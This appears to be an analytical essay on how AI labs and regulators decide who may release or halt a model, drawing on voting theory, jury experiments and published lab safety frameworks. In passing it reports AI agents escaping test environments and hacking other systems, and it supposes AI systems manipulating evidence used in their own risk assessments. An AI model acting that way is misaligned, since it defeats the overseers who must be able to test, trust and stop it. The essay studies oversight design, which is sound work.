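| Approvals required | Evidence when a doubter decides | Evidence when a supporter decides | Best vote when β is 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 1,024 | Approve either way |
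| 4 | 4 | 64 | Vote one's own judgement |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4 | Refuse either way |
| 2 | 1/64 | 1/4 | Refuse either way |
| 1 | 1/1,024 | 1/64 | Refuse either way |

Only the 4-of-5 rule gives reviewers no reason to vote against their own judgement. It is also the best rule at these stakes if reviewers vote sincerely. Austen-Smith and Banks found that, when reviewers are equally good, sincere voting is rational under a rule exactly when that rule is the best one for sincere voters.

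Under unanimity, the doubters can't all approve every time, because five automatic approvals would provide no evidence. In one equilibrium, each doubter approves 16% of the time, just often enough that a doubter whose vote decides is indifferent between approving and rejecting. The panel then releases 40% of safe models instead of 33%, and 0.37% of dangerous ones instead of 0.03%. Its earnings rise from 30.8 to 34.1 per 100 models. The reviewers share the project's aim, and they are partly correcting a rule that is too strict for the stakes.

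In another equilibrium, two reviewers approve everything and the other three vote their own judgement. If one of the first two doubts a project, their vote changes the outcome only when the other three all approve. That leaves evidence of 16, so approving is right. The panel then earns 40.6, the same as a chain of three. Nobody reading the release form could tell that its five signatures reflect only three judgements.

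Neither equilibrium comes near the 63.3 that the same people earn under a 4-of-5 rule.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to criminal juries, where people generally expect unanimity to protect the innocent. They found that a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and that a larger jury may convict an innocent defendant more often. The running example behaves the same way, as the table shows for the case where all reviewers must approve and the doubters have adjusted their votes.

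| Reviewers | Doubters who approve | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Earnings per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 40% | 0.37% | 34.1 |
| 10 | 49% | 34% | 0.54% | 27.1 |
| 20 | 72% | 31% | 0.61% | 23.7 |
| Unlimited | Nearly all | 29% | 0.68% | 20.5 |

If ten reviewers voted sincerely, a dangerous model would get through about once in ten million times. When they vote strategically, one gets through once in 187 times, and adding more reviewers raises that rate. Requiring another signature can therefore increase the danger once reviewers start to count on one another, contrary to the usual argument that it can only reduce it.

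Having reviewers vote in turn, as in a chain, doesn't avoid the problem. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes that Dekel and Piccione (2000) showed that the same predictions hold for sequential votes. Whether a reviewer votes first or last, their vote decides the result only if the other four approve, so each reviewer should assume those four approvals when deciding how to vote.

The argument depends on the other approvals being independent evidence. If the reviewers' mistakes are correlated, with ρ = 0.6, four approvals and one rejection multiply the odds of safety by only about 3.5 instead of 64. A doubter on a panel that requires unanimity should then refuse. This fits the earlier finding that requiring five approvals is best when reviewers are this strongly correlated.

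The same reasoning applies to halting. Suppose the project released its models under the 4-of-5 rule, and five reviewers then judge new evidence from use and must all vote to halt a model before it is stopped. A reviewer who thinks the model is safe affects the outcome only if the other four vote to halt, so they should sometimes vote to halt too. With the stakes of the running example, this cuts missed halts only from 67% to 60%, so strategic voting doesn't make up for a bad halting rule.

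### Talking first, or trying again

The argument so far assumes that jurors don't talk before they vote. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added two features of real trials to the model, communication between jurors and a mistrial when they can't agree. Coughlan found general conditions under which sincere voting is then an equilibrium, and showed that unanimity does better than any other rule when jurors vote sincerely.

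Suppose the five reviewers hold an honest show of hands before the real vote. If four support the release and one doubts it, everyone knows that the evidence is 64, and all five should approve, including the doubter. If two doubt it, the evidence is 4 and all five should refuse. Because the reviewers have pooled what they know, the panel makes the same decisions under unanimity as under the 4-of-5 rule, and earns the same 63.3.

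The show of hands has to be honest, and that depends on the reviewers having similar aims. Suppose one of the five is more cautious than the rest and wants evidence of at least 100. If one of the others has a doubt and admits it, the evidence is at most 64, and the cautious member blocks the release. If the doubter hides it, the cautious member may see five supporters and agree. Admitting the doubt changes the result only when everybody else supports the release, and in that case the doubter wants the release too, so the doubter has a reason to hide the doubt. Feddersen makes a related point in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), saying that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

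Allowing mistrials makes it easier for a doubter to vote honestly. Suppose a release needs five approvals, a final refusal needs five rejections, and any other result is a mistrial that sends the model to a new panel of five. If the other four reviewers approve, the model is probably safe, but a doubter's refusal now only sends it to another panel instead of blocking it. That does little harm if the model is safe and helps a lot if it isn't. In the running example, this procedure would eventually release 99.9% of safe models and 0.1% of dangerous ones, earning 93.9 out of a possible 95.

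That result is too good to expect in practice. Achieving it takes about 15 reviews per model on average, three times as many as a single panel, and each new panel must judge independently. If the second panel reads the same misleading test report as the first, a dangerous model gets several chances to pass, and a team under pressure to launch will be tempted to keep convening panels until one approves.

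### Coloured balls and jury votes

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way. The experimenters picked one of two jars. One held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held the reverse. Each member of a group drew one ball in private and then voted on which jar it was, so each had a signal that was right 70% of the time. One jar stood for a guilty defendant. Groups of three or six decided by majority or needed unanimity to "convict". Some held a straw poll first.

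Under unanimity without a straw poll, theory predicts that people whose ball points to innocence will still vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The subjects did so 36% and 48% of the time. Under majority rule, where the theory gives them little or no reason to vote against their signal, they did so 6% and 21% of the time. Many people therefore responded to the rule in the predicted direction, but those in groups of six did so much less than predicted.

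That moderate shortfall makes a large difference to the group's verdict, because unanimity multiplies six individual probabilities together. If everyone with a guilty signal votes guilty, the predicted behaviour would make a group of six convict an innocent defendant 19% of the time, while the observed voting rate of 48% implies only about 7%. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, the six-person groups convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group results with a model in which people make mistakes, and make more of them when the mistakes matter less.

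In the groups with a straw poll, most subjects revealed their signals, consistent with Coughlan's argument. They all earned more for a correct group decision, so they had no reason to deceive one another. They also knew how accurate the signals were, which nobody reviewing a new AI model does. A reviewer who can't quantify colleagues' accuracy may follow a vaguer version of the same reasoning ("the others would have spotted it") without being able to calculate when it stops holding.

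### When one person can act alone

In a polyarchy, the reasoning is reversed. A supporter's vote decides the result only if everyone else has refused. With five reviewers, one approval and four rejections divide the odds of safety by 64, so the supporter should refuse too.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises when each of several well-meaning people can take some step alone. The step happens whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile, and that person has probably overestimated its value. In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think that publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and discloses it at a conference. The winner's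 curse in auction theory is similar, in that the bidder who wins an oil lease tends to be the one who overestimated the oil.

They proposed a *principle of conformity* as a remedy, under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone than their own judgement suggests. These people could talk to the others and decide together. If that isn't possible, they could do the calculation above and ask what it would mean if nobody else had acted, or they could defer to what the group as a whole would probably choose.

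In the running example, a polyarchy of five sincere reviewers loses 577 per 100 models. Reviewers who reason from the case in which their own vote decides the outcome never release anything, because even a single approval with no rejections multiplies the odds by only 4. They earn nothing, which is much better than losing 577, but they could earn 63.3 by counting votes.

When the stakes are lower, reviewers can sometimes act on their own approval. Suppose half the models are dangerous and a dangerous one loses as much as a safe one gains. A polyarchy of five sincere reviewers then earns 16.4 per 100 models. It earns 25.8 if each supporter acts on their own approval only 44% of the time, and a simple majority earns 44.2. Private restraint therefore recovers only about a third of what the polyarchy loses by not counting votes, so the most useful part of the principle, where people can reach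 each other, is the advice to ask first.

Applying the principle mechanically could do harm when any one person can halt a model. The curse predicts too many halts under such a rule, but it assumes that people act whenever their own judgement favours acting. Airline crews abandon only about 3% of the landings that their rules tell them to abandon, so they don't fit that assumption. Telling them to hold back further because a more cautious colleague might be wrong would worsen the larger error, which is failing to abandon landings. The curse is also weaker when the step is easy to reverse, so it matters less for a one-day pause than for publishing a virus.

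### Passing proposals up the line

Sah and Stiglitz's model of standards and the strategic argument both predict that a manager with more superiors to check the work will pass more proposals up. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) contrasts this with the opposite prediction from organisational psychology. There, middle managers in tall hierarchies are expected to hold more back, partly because they fear a superior's bad opinion and partly because they feel that nothing they send up will affect what happens.

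Reitzig and Maciejovsky first looked at about 10,000 assessments of ideas for new products and processes at a large consumer-goods company. In some cases, middle managers passed fewer ideas up the steeper the hierarchy around them, which is the opposite of what Sah and Stiglitz predict. Field data of this kind can't easily show why. Reitzig and Maciejovsky considered two motives, a feeling of having little control over the outcome and a fear of being criticised for mistakes. They built both into a simulation to work out when each prediction should hold, then ran a laboratory experiment to separate them. Subjects became much less willing to pass ideas up when they believed their efforts gave them little control over the final outcome, and this was enough to make the overall effect of hierarchy negative. Fear of criticism seemed to play a minor part.

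At the end of their 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz suggest that their model might explain why people in apparently important posts feel powerless. The more important a decision is, the more people have to approve it, and the less any one of them counts. They treat the feeling as an unavoidable by-product of guarding against error. Reitzig and Maciejovsky's experiment suggests that the feeling also affects the errors an organisation makes.

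If managers become less willing to pass things up as the chain grows, a long chain is stricter than the formula pⁿ implies. This leads to more needless refusals of releases, and it is dangerous when the decision is whether to halt a model. Suppose a warning about a running model has to pass three people in turn, each of whom recognises a real danger 80% of the time. It gets through 51% of the time. If the first person reports only half of the dangers they recognise, because reporting never seems to change anything, that falls to 26%. The people at the top then see fewer warnings and may conclude that the model is safer. The experiment implies that letting people see what became of their last warning would address the larger of the two motives, while promising not to punish false alarms would address the smaller.

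### Reviewers who want different things

These reviewers all want the same outcome and differ only in what they believe. In most organisations, the sales director and the safety director also disagree about what counts as a good result. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) works out what an organisation appears to want when its members disagree in this way. The unitary actor assumption treats a firm as one person with one set of preferences.

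They start from each member's *utility function*, which records how much the member values a project, and convert it into the probability that the member approves. They combine these probabilities under the organisation's approval rule, then find the utility function that would make a single person behave as the organisation does. In the common logit version of the conversion, a utility of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, 3 means 95% and −2 means 12%. The table applies this conversion to two members.

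| Members' utilities | Average | Both must approve | Either may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 0.5 | −2.05 | 3.13 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1.10 | 1.10 |

In the first row, the organisation that requires both approvals behaves almost exactly like its more cautious member, and the one that requires either approval behaves like its bolder member. Csaszar and Eklund found that this holds generally. Unanimity approximates the lowest of the members' utilities at each point, which makes an organisation more risk-averse, and polyarchy approximates the highest, which makes it more risk-seeking. Under either rule, the average of the members' preferences is a poor guide to the group's, although some earlier research, on families choosing holidays for example, had assumed the two were the same.

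The approximation is worst when the members agree and are unsure, as in the second row. There, the organisation is cautious or bold even though neither member is. That part of the effect comes from chance disagreement, which Sah and Stiglitz's original model describes.

The result makes the choice of reviewers as important as the choice of k. Under a unanimous release rule, a new member can only make the panel more cautious. If any one reviewer can halt a model, the most cautious member in effect decides whether it keeps running, while the member most attached to the model decides if a halt must be unanimous. A 4-of-5 approval rule lets the panel overrule its most cautious member, which helps when that reviewer is obstinate but does harm when the objection is right.

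### Gridlock and the temptation to drop a check

Reviewers who disagree for long enough may start to argue about the approval rule instead of the proposal. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, studied this in a laboratory experiment about politics. An executive and a legislature each propose either a reform or the status quo. Under checks and balances, a reform needs both of them, as in a hierarchy of two reviewers. Under special powers, the executive decides alone and takes something for itself at the voters' expense. The subjects played the voters and chose between the two rules.

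The subjects knew whether each politician was reformist, conservative or unbiased. Reformists always propose the reform, conservatives never do, and unbiased politicians propose it only if it is beneficial. Subjects didn't know whether the reform was beneficial, only the probability q that it was. If a wrong policy lowers a voter's payoff by a and special powers lower it by r, then dropping the check when a reformist executive faces a conservative legislature changes the voter's expected payoff by a(2q − 1) − r. The table uses invented values of 10 for a and 2 for r.

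| Who disagrees | Value of dropping the check |
|---|---|
| Reformist executive, conservative legislature, q = 0.7 | 2 |
| Reformist executive, conservative legislature, q = 0.3 | −6 |
| Unbiased executive proposes reform, conservative legislature | 8 |
| Reformist executive, unbiased legislature refuses | −12 |

A voter should therefore drop the check in the first and third cases and keep it in the others, especially in the last, where the legislature's refusal proves that the reform is harmful.

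The subjects made choices in 14 scenarios. Gridlock made them more likely to choose special powers in all four kinds of case, including the two where this reduced their expected earnings. They weakened the check even when an unbiased legislature had in effect told them that the reform was bad. Forteza and colleagues tested whether subjects' mistakes, risk aversion, gender, political affiliation or liking for strong leaders explained this. They found no significant differences, but warn that the tests may have been too weak to detect any. Most subjects saw neutral wording about "decision-makers" and "rules", and political wording gave similar results.

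The experimenters may have encouraged the effect by asking subjects in every scenario whether there was gridlock, which drew attention to it. Forteza and colleagues reply that leaders who want special powers draw attention to gridlock far more forcefully. When Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's congress in 1992, complaining that it blocked his government's work, 71% of people polled supported the closure.

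People inside an organisation have more at stake and more information than laboratory subjects, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a safety reviewer who refuses a release still looks like an obstacle to everyone waiting for it, whether the refusal comes from bias or from evidence. The procedure for changing an approval rule therefore needs as much care as the rule itself. If a release needs four approvals out of five but three members can vote to lower the threshold, those three can get the release approved on their own.

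## Who can deploy and who can halt in AI projects

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest public AI models, and each publishes a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Named officers or bodies make these decisions, rather than panels that count votes, but many of the rules can still be written in k-of-n form. The frameworks are much clearer about who approves a release than about who stops a running model.

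### Who approves a release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the company's Risk Report is adequate and decide on any deployment that follows from it. The company publishes this risk assessment every three to six months. The policy has no provision for a disagreement between the two. But the officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, so the natural reading is that a release needs approval from both, as in a hierarchy of two, and that a disagreement leaves the model unreleased.

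Anthropic may defend a release by *marginal risk*, the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models pose similar dangers. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect some of the directors, must also explicitly approve the Risk Report. If each body counts as one reviewer, the rule changes from 2-of-2 to 4-of-4. In the running example, a chain of four earns more than a chain of two, so the extra approvals would be worth having. But this assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes, which may not hold because all four read the same report.

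The marginal-risk argument needs the extra scrutiny because it can greatly lower the stakes ratio, β. With a β of 10.5, a panel of five should require four approvals. If nine tenths of the harm would happen anyway through competitors' models, β falls to 1.05 and three approvals are enough. If several developers each reason this way, they could all be right about what the others will do and still release models that none of them would release if the others held back.

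OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the decision to deploy a model to OpenAI Leadership. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group drawn from several parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The group can't block a deployment, so formally Leadership is a single reviewer. The Board's Safety and Security Committee oversees Leadership's decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

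Releases that reach Anthropic's Board need its approval. At OpenAI, a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, so a model the committee never examines is released. Suppose the committee would stop 80% of the dangerous releases it examined, but examined only half of them. It would then stop 40% of all dangerous releases. Requiring the committee's approval would raise this to 90%, because the unexamined half would also stay unreleased, but so would half of the safe models.

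Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. A day earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

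OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, adds a condition that, on paper, no vote can waive. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as past a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it. This sets a cautious default for assessing a model's capability, but people still have to judge what level of risk is acceptable.

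Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the least detail about who decides. Once a model reaches one of the listed capability levels, the company can release it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't identify this function or its members, or explain how they reach a decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, calls the governance section thin and notes that outsiders have little ability to hold the company to account.

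Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases by either company. In June 2024, the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed it. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the newspaper that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after learning of the tests. If so, the review failed twice, first when Microsoft skipped the board's approval and again when the board did not act to halt the rollout.

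### Who can stop a running model

As written, Anthropic's policy does not name anyone who can halt a running model. If either the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can block a release, the matching rule for halting would let either of them stop the model alone.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, came closer to an automatic halt. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge, partly because one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Somebody now has to decide to stop the work, where missing safeguards used to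 be enough. Anthropic (2026) points out that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and the policy still commits it to delays in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

Changing the policy takes more agreement than approving an ordinary release. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. So the two people who decide on releases can't loosen the rule by themselves, though the February change shows that the people behind a pledge to stop can still drop it.

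In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say who would have to believe it. He also announced a smaller step. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving future models (quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

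Under the waiting period, nobody may use the model for this research through day 14, and from day 15 anyone may, without a further vote. The wait helps if reviewers use it to look for trouble and can extend it when they find some. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time, but scheduling longer waits does not by itself let reviewers extend one. Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly short for the danger Amodei describes.

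Companies without a published halting rule still sometimes pause their work. Parekh reports that Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called this a training delay, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in general releases. OpenAI has also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and considers this a competitive disadvantage. These pauses show that leaders can halt their own projects, but not whether anyone else in the company could.

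OpenAI has the most developed arrangements for halting AI work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns incidents to response teams, who investigate and act to contain them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop the models running across its research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops, so a broken safeguard halts the work, as in a reactor's protection system. But the 35 seconds don't include the time between an alarm and the decision to intervene. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that didn't lead to the expected stop. A faster switch helps in such a case only if somebody has the authority to use it and knows they have it.

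The same framework contains the start of a proper halting rule. When OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it records why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the company also named a person who must halt the model when one of those conditions arises, the approval would lapse at that point. Google DeepMind's process could be extended in a similar way. After a release, the company sends important changes in the safety case, its written argument that a model is safe enough, back to the same governance function, but the stated result is a revised assessment, with no step for withdrawing the model.

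### Powers outside the company

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* Under the AI Act, a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release such a model, but the Commission can order a halt. By default, the model stays on the market until the Commission acts.

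A market restriction is a limited way to halt a model because it applies only in the EU and only to supply to customers, while some of the risks Anthropic describes come from models working inside the company that made them. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's October report on the Commission's enquiries.

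The United States may have used a comparable power once. In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, the blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026) says in passing that the US government pulled Claude Fable 5 around June. He gives no legal basis there, and one blog is weak evidence.

Outside experts now work inside the companies too, but mainly to observe and report rather than to decide. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company opened its offices in November to assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic's policy calls for an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that matters. The reviewers publish their disagreements, but the company can still go ahead. Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had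 met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is also its definition of "highly capable", so this review now applies to any heavily redacted report on such a model.

| | Who must approve a release | As a k-of-n rule | Who can halt a running model | If people disagree or do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usual case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 2-of-2, on the natural reading | Nobody named | Model stays unreleased, or keeps running |
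| Anthropic, marginal-risk case | The same two, the Board and the Trust | 4-of-4, counting each body once | Nobody named | Same |
| OpenAI | Leadership, with advice | 1-of-1, and a Board committee can delay | Response teams contain incidents; no vote specified | Release goes ahead unless the committee acts; a running model continues |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed governance function | Not stated | Nobody named | Model stays unreleased, or keeps running |
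| European Commission | No approval needed | None | The Commission, within the EU market | Model stays on sale |

### Voting in a joint project

Governments might one day build advanced AI together, and people who plan for this look to older joint ventures. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) proposes one of them. Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran communications satellites. Its members' votes followed their investment, and the American member, Comsat, began with 61%. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share of the votes, which was initially about 73.5%. Comsat could therefore block these decisions but couldn't pass them alone.

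If an AI project used this as its only rule for important decisions, halting a model would also take 73.5% of the votes, so the largest member could keep a model running even if every other member wanted to halt it. The matching rule for halting would let members with more than 26.5% of the votes stop a model. The largest member could then do so alone, as could other members who together held about two thirds of the remaining votes.

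Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, in force from 1973, a substantive decision passed if at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three governors did, whatever their votes. Roughly, the counterpart for halting an AI model would let any four governors with more than a third of the votes stop it. Deploying and halting could use the same voting shares, but the founding document would have to set a separate threshold for each.

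CERN, the European physics laboratory and the other common model, gives each member state one vote and takes most decisions by simple majority, which favours neither starting nor stopping. It does, however, separate the two decisions in its machinery. Its largest collider runs a beam only while every connected protection system permits it. If any one of them withdraws its permission, the beam is removed in less than a thousandth of a second, without consulting the Council.

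The clearest attempt to write the difference into a political agreement came in 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. He insisted that no state should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the agreement, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. When members can veto enforcement, halting requires unanimity. The dispute suggests that joint projects may end up with such a rule because a government will more readily join a project that it can prevent from acting against it. A single list of vetoes would be easy to negotiate and would protect members from the needless halts they fear most, but it would make missed halts common.

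### How good are the reviewers?

The calculations for these arrangements depend on the reviewers' accuracy, and nobody has measured how often people correctly judge whether an advanced AI model is dangerous. The closest evidence concerns research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.

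With 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and the score of the best of several models tends to overstate its true rate. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

Choosing between two research proposals is a different task from spotting a dangerous model, so these figures don't directly estimate p1 and p2, but they give a sense of scale. The table treats each figure as a reviewer's chance of judging a model correctly, whether it is safe or dangerous, and assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently.

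| Reviewer is right | One approval multiplies the odds of safety by | Four approvals, one rejection | Five approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 77% | 3.3 | 38 | 421 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 |

With a β of 10.5, four approvals from five reviewers who are each right 77% of the time justify a release, but five out of five approvals from reviewers who are right 60% of the time do not. An AI reviewer that is right 60% of the time would deserve about a third of the weight of a human vote, and less if several AI judges make the same mistakes.

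The companies already use AI in this work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. A second reader may well catch errors in the argument, and AI models have become very good at checking mathematics and code. But a model is the least independent reviewer available for an assessment of its own model family. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by recommending that, if AI systems come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, the standards of evidence should be very high and include a check on whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

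The human figure is worrying too. If experienced people agree with the expert label only about three times in four, a release decision that depends on one person's reading of the evidence is unreliable, however careful that person is.

### Whether staff will object

A reviewer who spots a danger also has to report it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking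 to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company can have good reason to protect secrets that its staff share too freely, and it can also use a secrecy rule to get rid of critics. But colleagues deciding whether to raise a concern will act on what they believe happened. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

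Even a moderate reluctance to voice doubts would do a lot of damage. Suppose five reviewers each err 20% of the time, and a release needs four approvals. If, one time in four, reviewers who have a doubt suppress it and approve, the panel lets through 8.7% of dangerous models instead of 0.7%. In the running example, its earnings fall from 63.3 per 100 models to a loss of 7.7. Requiring all five approvals would raise earnings to 31.9, but nobody reading the minutes would know to change the rule, because they would see more agreement than before and probably take it as good news.

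Written protections can reduce this. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously to a choice of recipients, promises protection from retaliation, and bars the company from imposing non-disparagement agreements that would stop people raising safety concerns publicly. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a Board member must be among the recipients. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors, including METR, cover discussions with employees, which could give staff an approved way to tell an outsider about their worries. Such rules cover breaches and interviews better than ordinary dissent. A researcher who thinks a test result looks odd has no breach to report, and is more likely to consider how the last person who objected was treated.

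### Release in steps

A developer can release a model to some users before others. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

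A selective release changes the stakes ratio β, because the chosen users are mostly people who defend software, and the ability that makes a public release dangerous is useful to them. A project can therefore have a β above 10 for a public release and below 1 for a selective one, so it would be a mistake to decide on both in a single vote.

Releasing a model in stages also produces evidence about whether it is safe. Suppose three of five reviewers approve a model in the running example. The odds that it is safe are 76 to 1, and a dangerous release loses 200 times the gain from a safe one, so releasing it to everybody would lose 1.6 times that gain on average. Now suppose the project first releases it to 5% of its eventual use, in a trial that raises an alarm about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. The trial loses 0.08 times the gain from a safe release on average. If it raises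 no alarm, the odds that the model is safe rise to 304 to 1, and a full release is worthwhile. The two steps together gain about 0.18 on average, which makes the staged release worthwhile.

The example assumes that 5% of the use brings 5% of the harm. That is reasonable for misuse by customers, but a model that breaks out of its test environment can do as much harm with ten users as with ten million. For dangers of that kind, the first step carries the full risk and should need the full vote. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, lets the company skip its main capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. That would not be sensible if "low-risk" referred only to the number of users.

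Small steps can also gradually lower a standard, as they did at NASA, if reviewers treat each uneventful stage as proof of safety and ask only whether the next one is a little larger. Each stage should be required to provide the evidence that would have justified stopping there. Otherwise, four cautious votes can lead to a release that nobody would have approved in a single vote.

### One accountable decision-maker or several vetoes

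Most of these frameworks give the final decision to one person or a very small group. One argument for this is that it concentrates responsibility. A chief executive who must personally approve a release can't rely on somebody later to catch a mistake, as reviewers in a long chain do when they approve things they doubt. One person can also weigh arguments that a vote count leaves out, and can act within minutes when a model has to be stopped.

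A single decision-maker who ignores advice does badly when the stakes are high. In the running example, a single reviewer who errs 20% of the time loses 124 per 100 models. A decision-maker who listens to five honest advisers and releases a model when four approve earns 63.3, the same as a 4-of-5 panel. So the case for a single decision-maker depends on the advisers being honest and on the decision-maker taking full account of the harm.

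The second condition is harder for a company to meet, because the firm collects most of the gain from a release while outsiders bear much of the harm. If that leads a chief executive to act as if β were 1, three approvals out of five will seem enough. In the running example, that rule earns about as much as giving five people a veto each. But if a dangerous release did ten times more harm, the three-approval rule would lose heavily, while the vetoes would still make a gain. Vetoes are therefore safer when nobody knows how bad the worst case is, or when the person in charge has reasons to underrate it.

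Commercial pressure doesn't always favour release. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a chief executive can't count on investors reacting that way each time.

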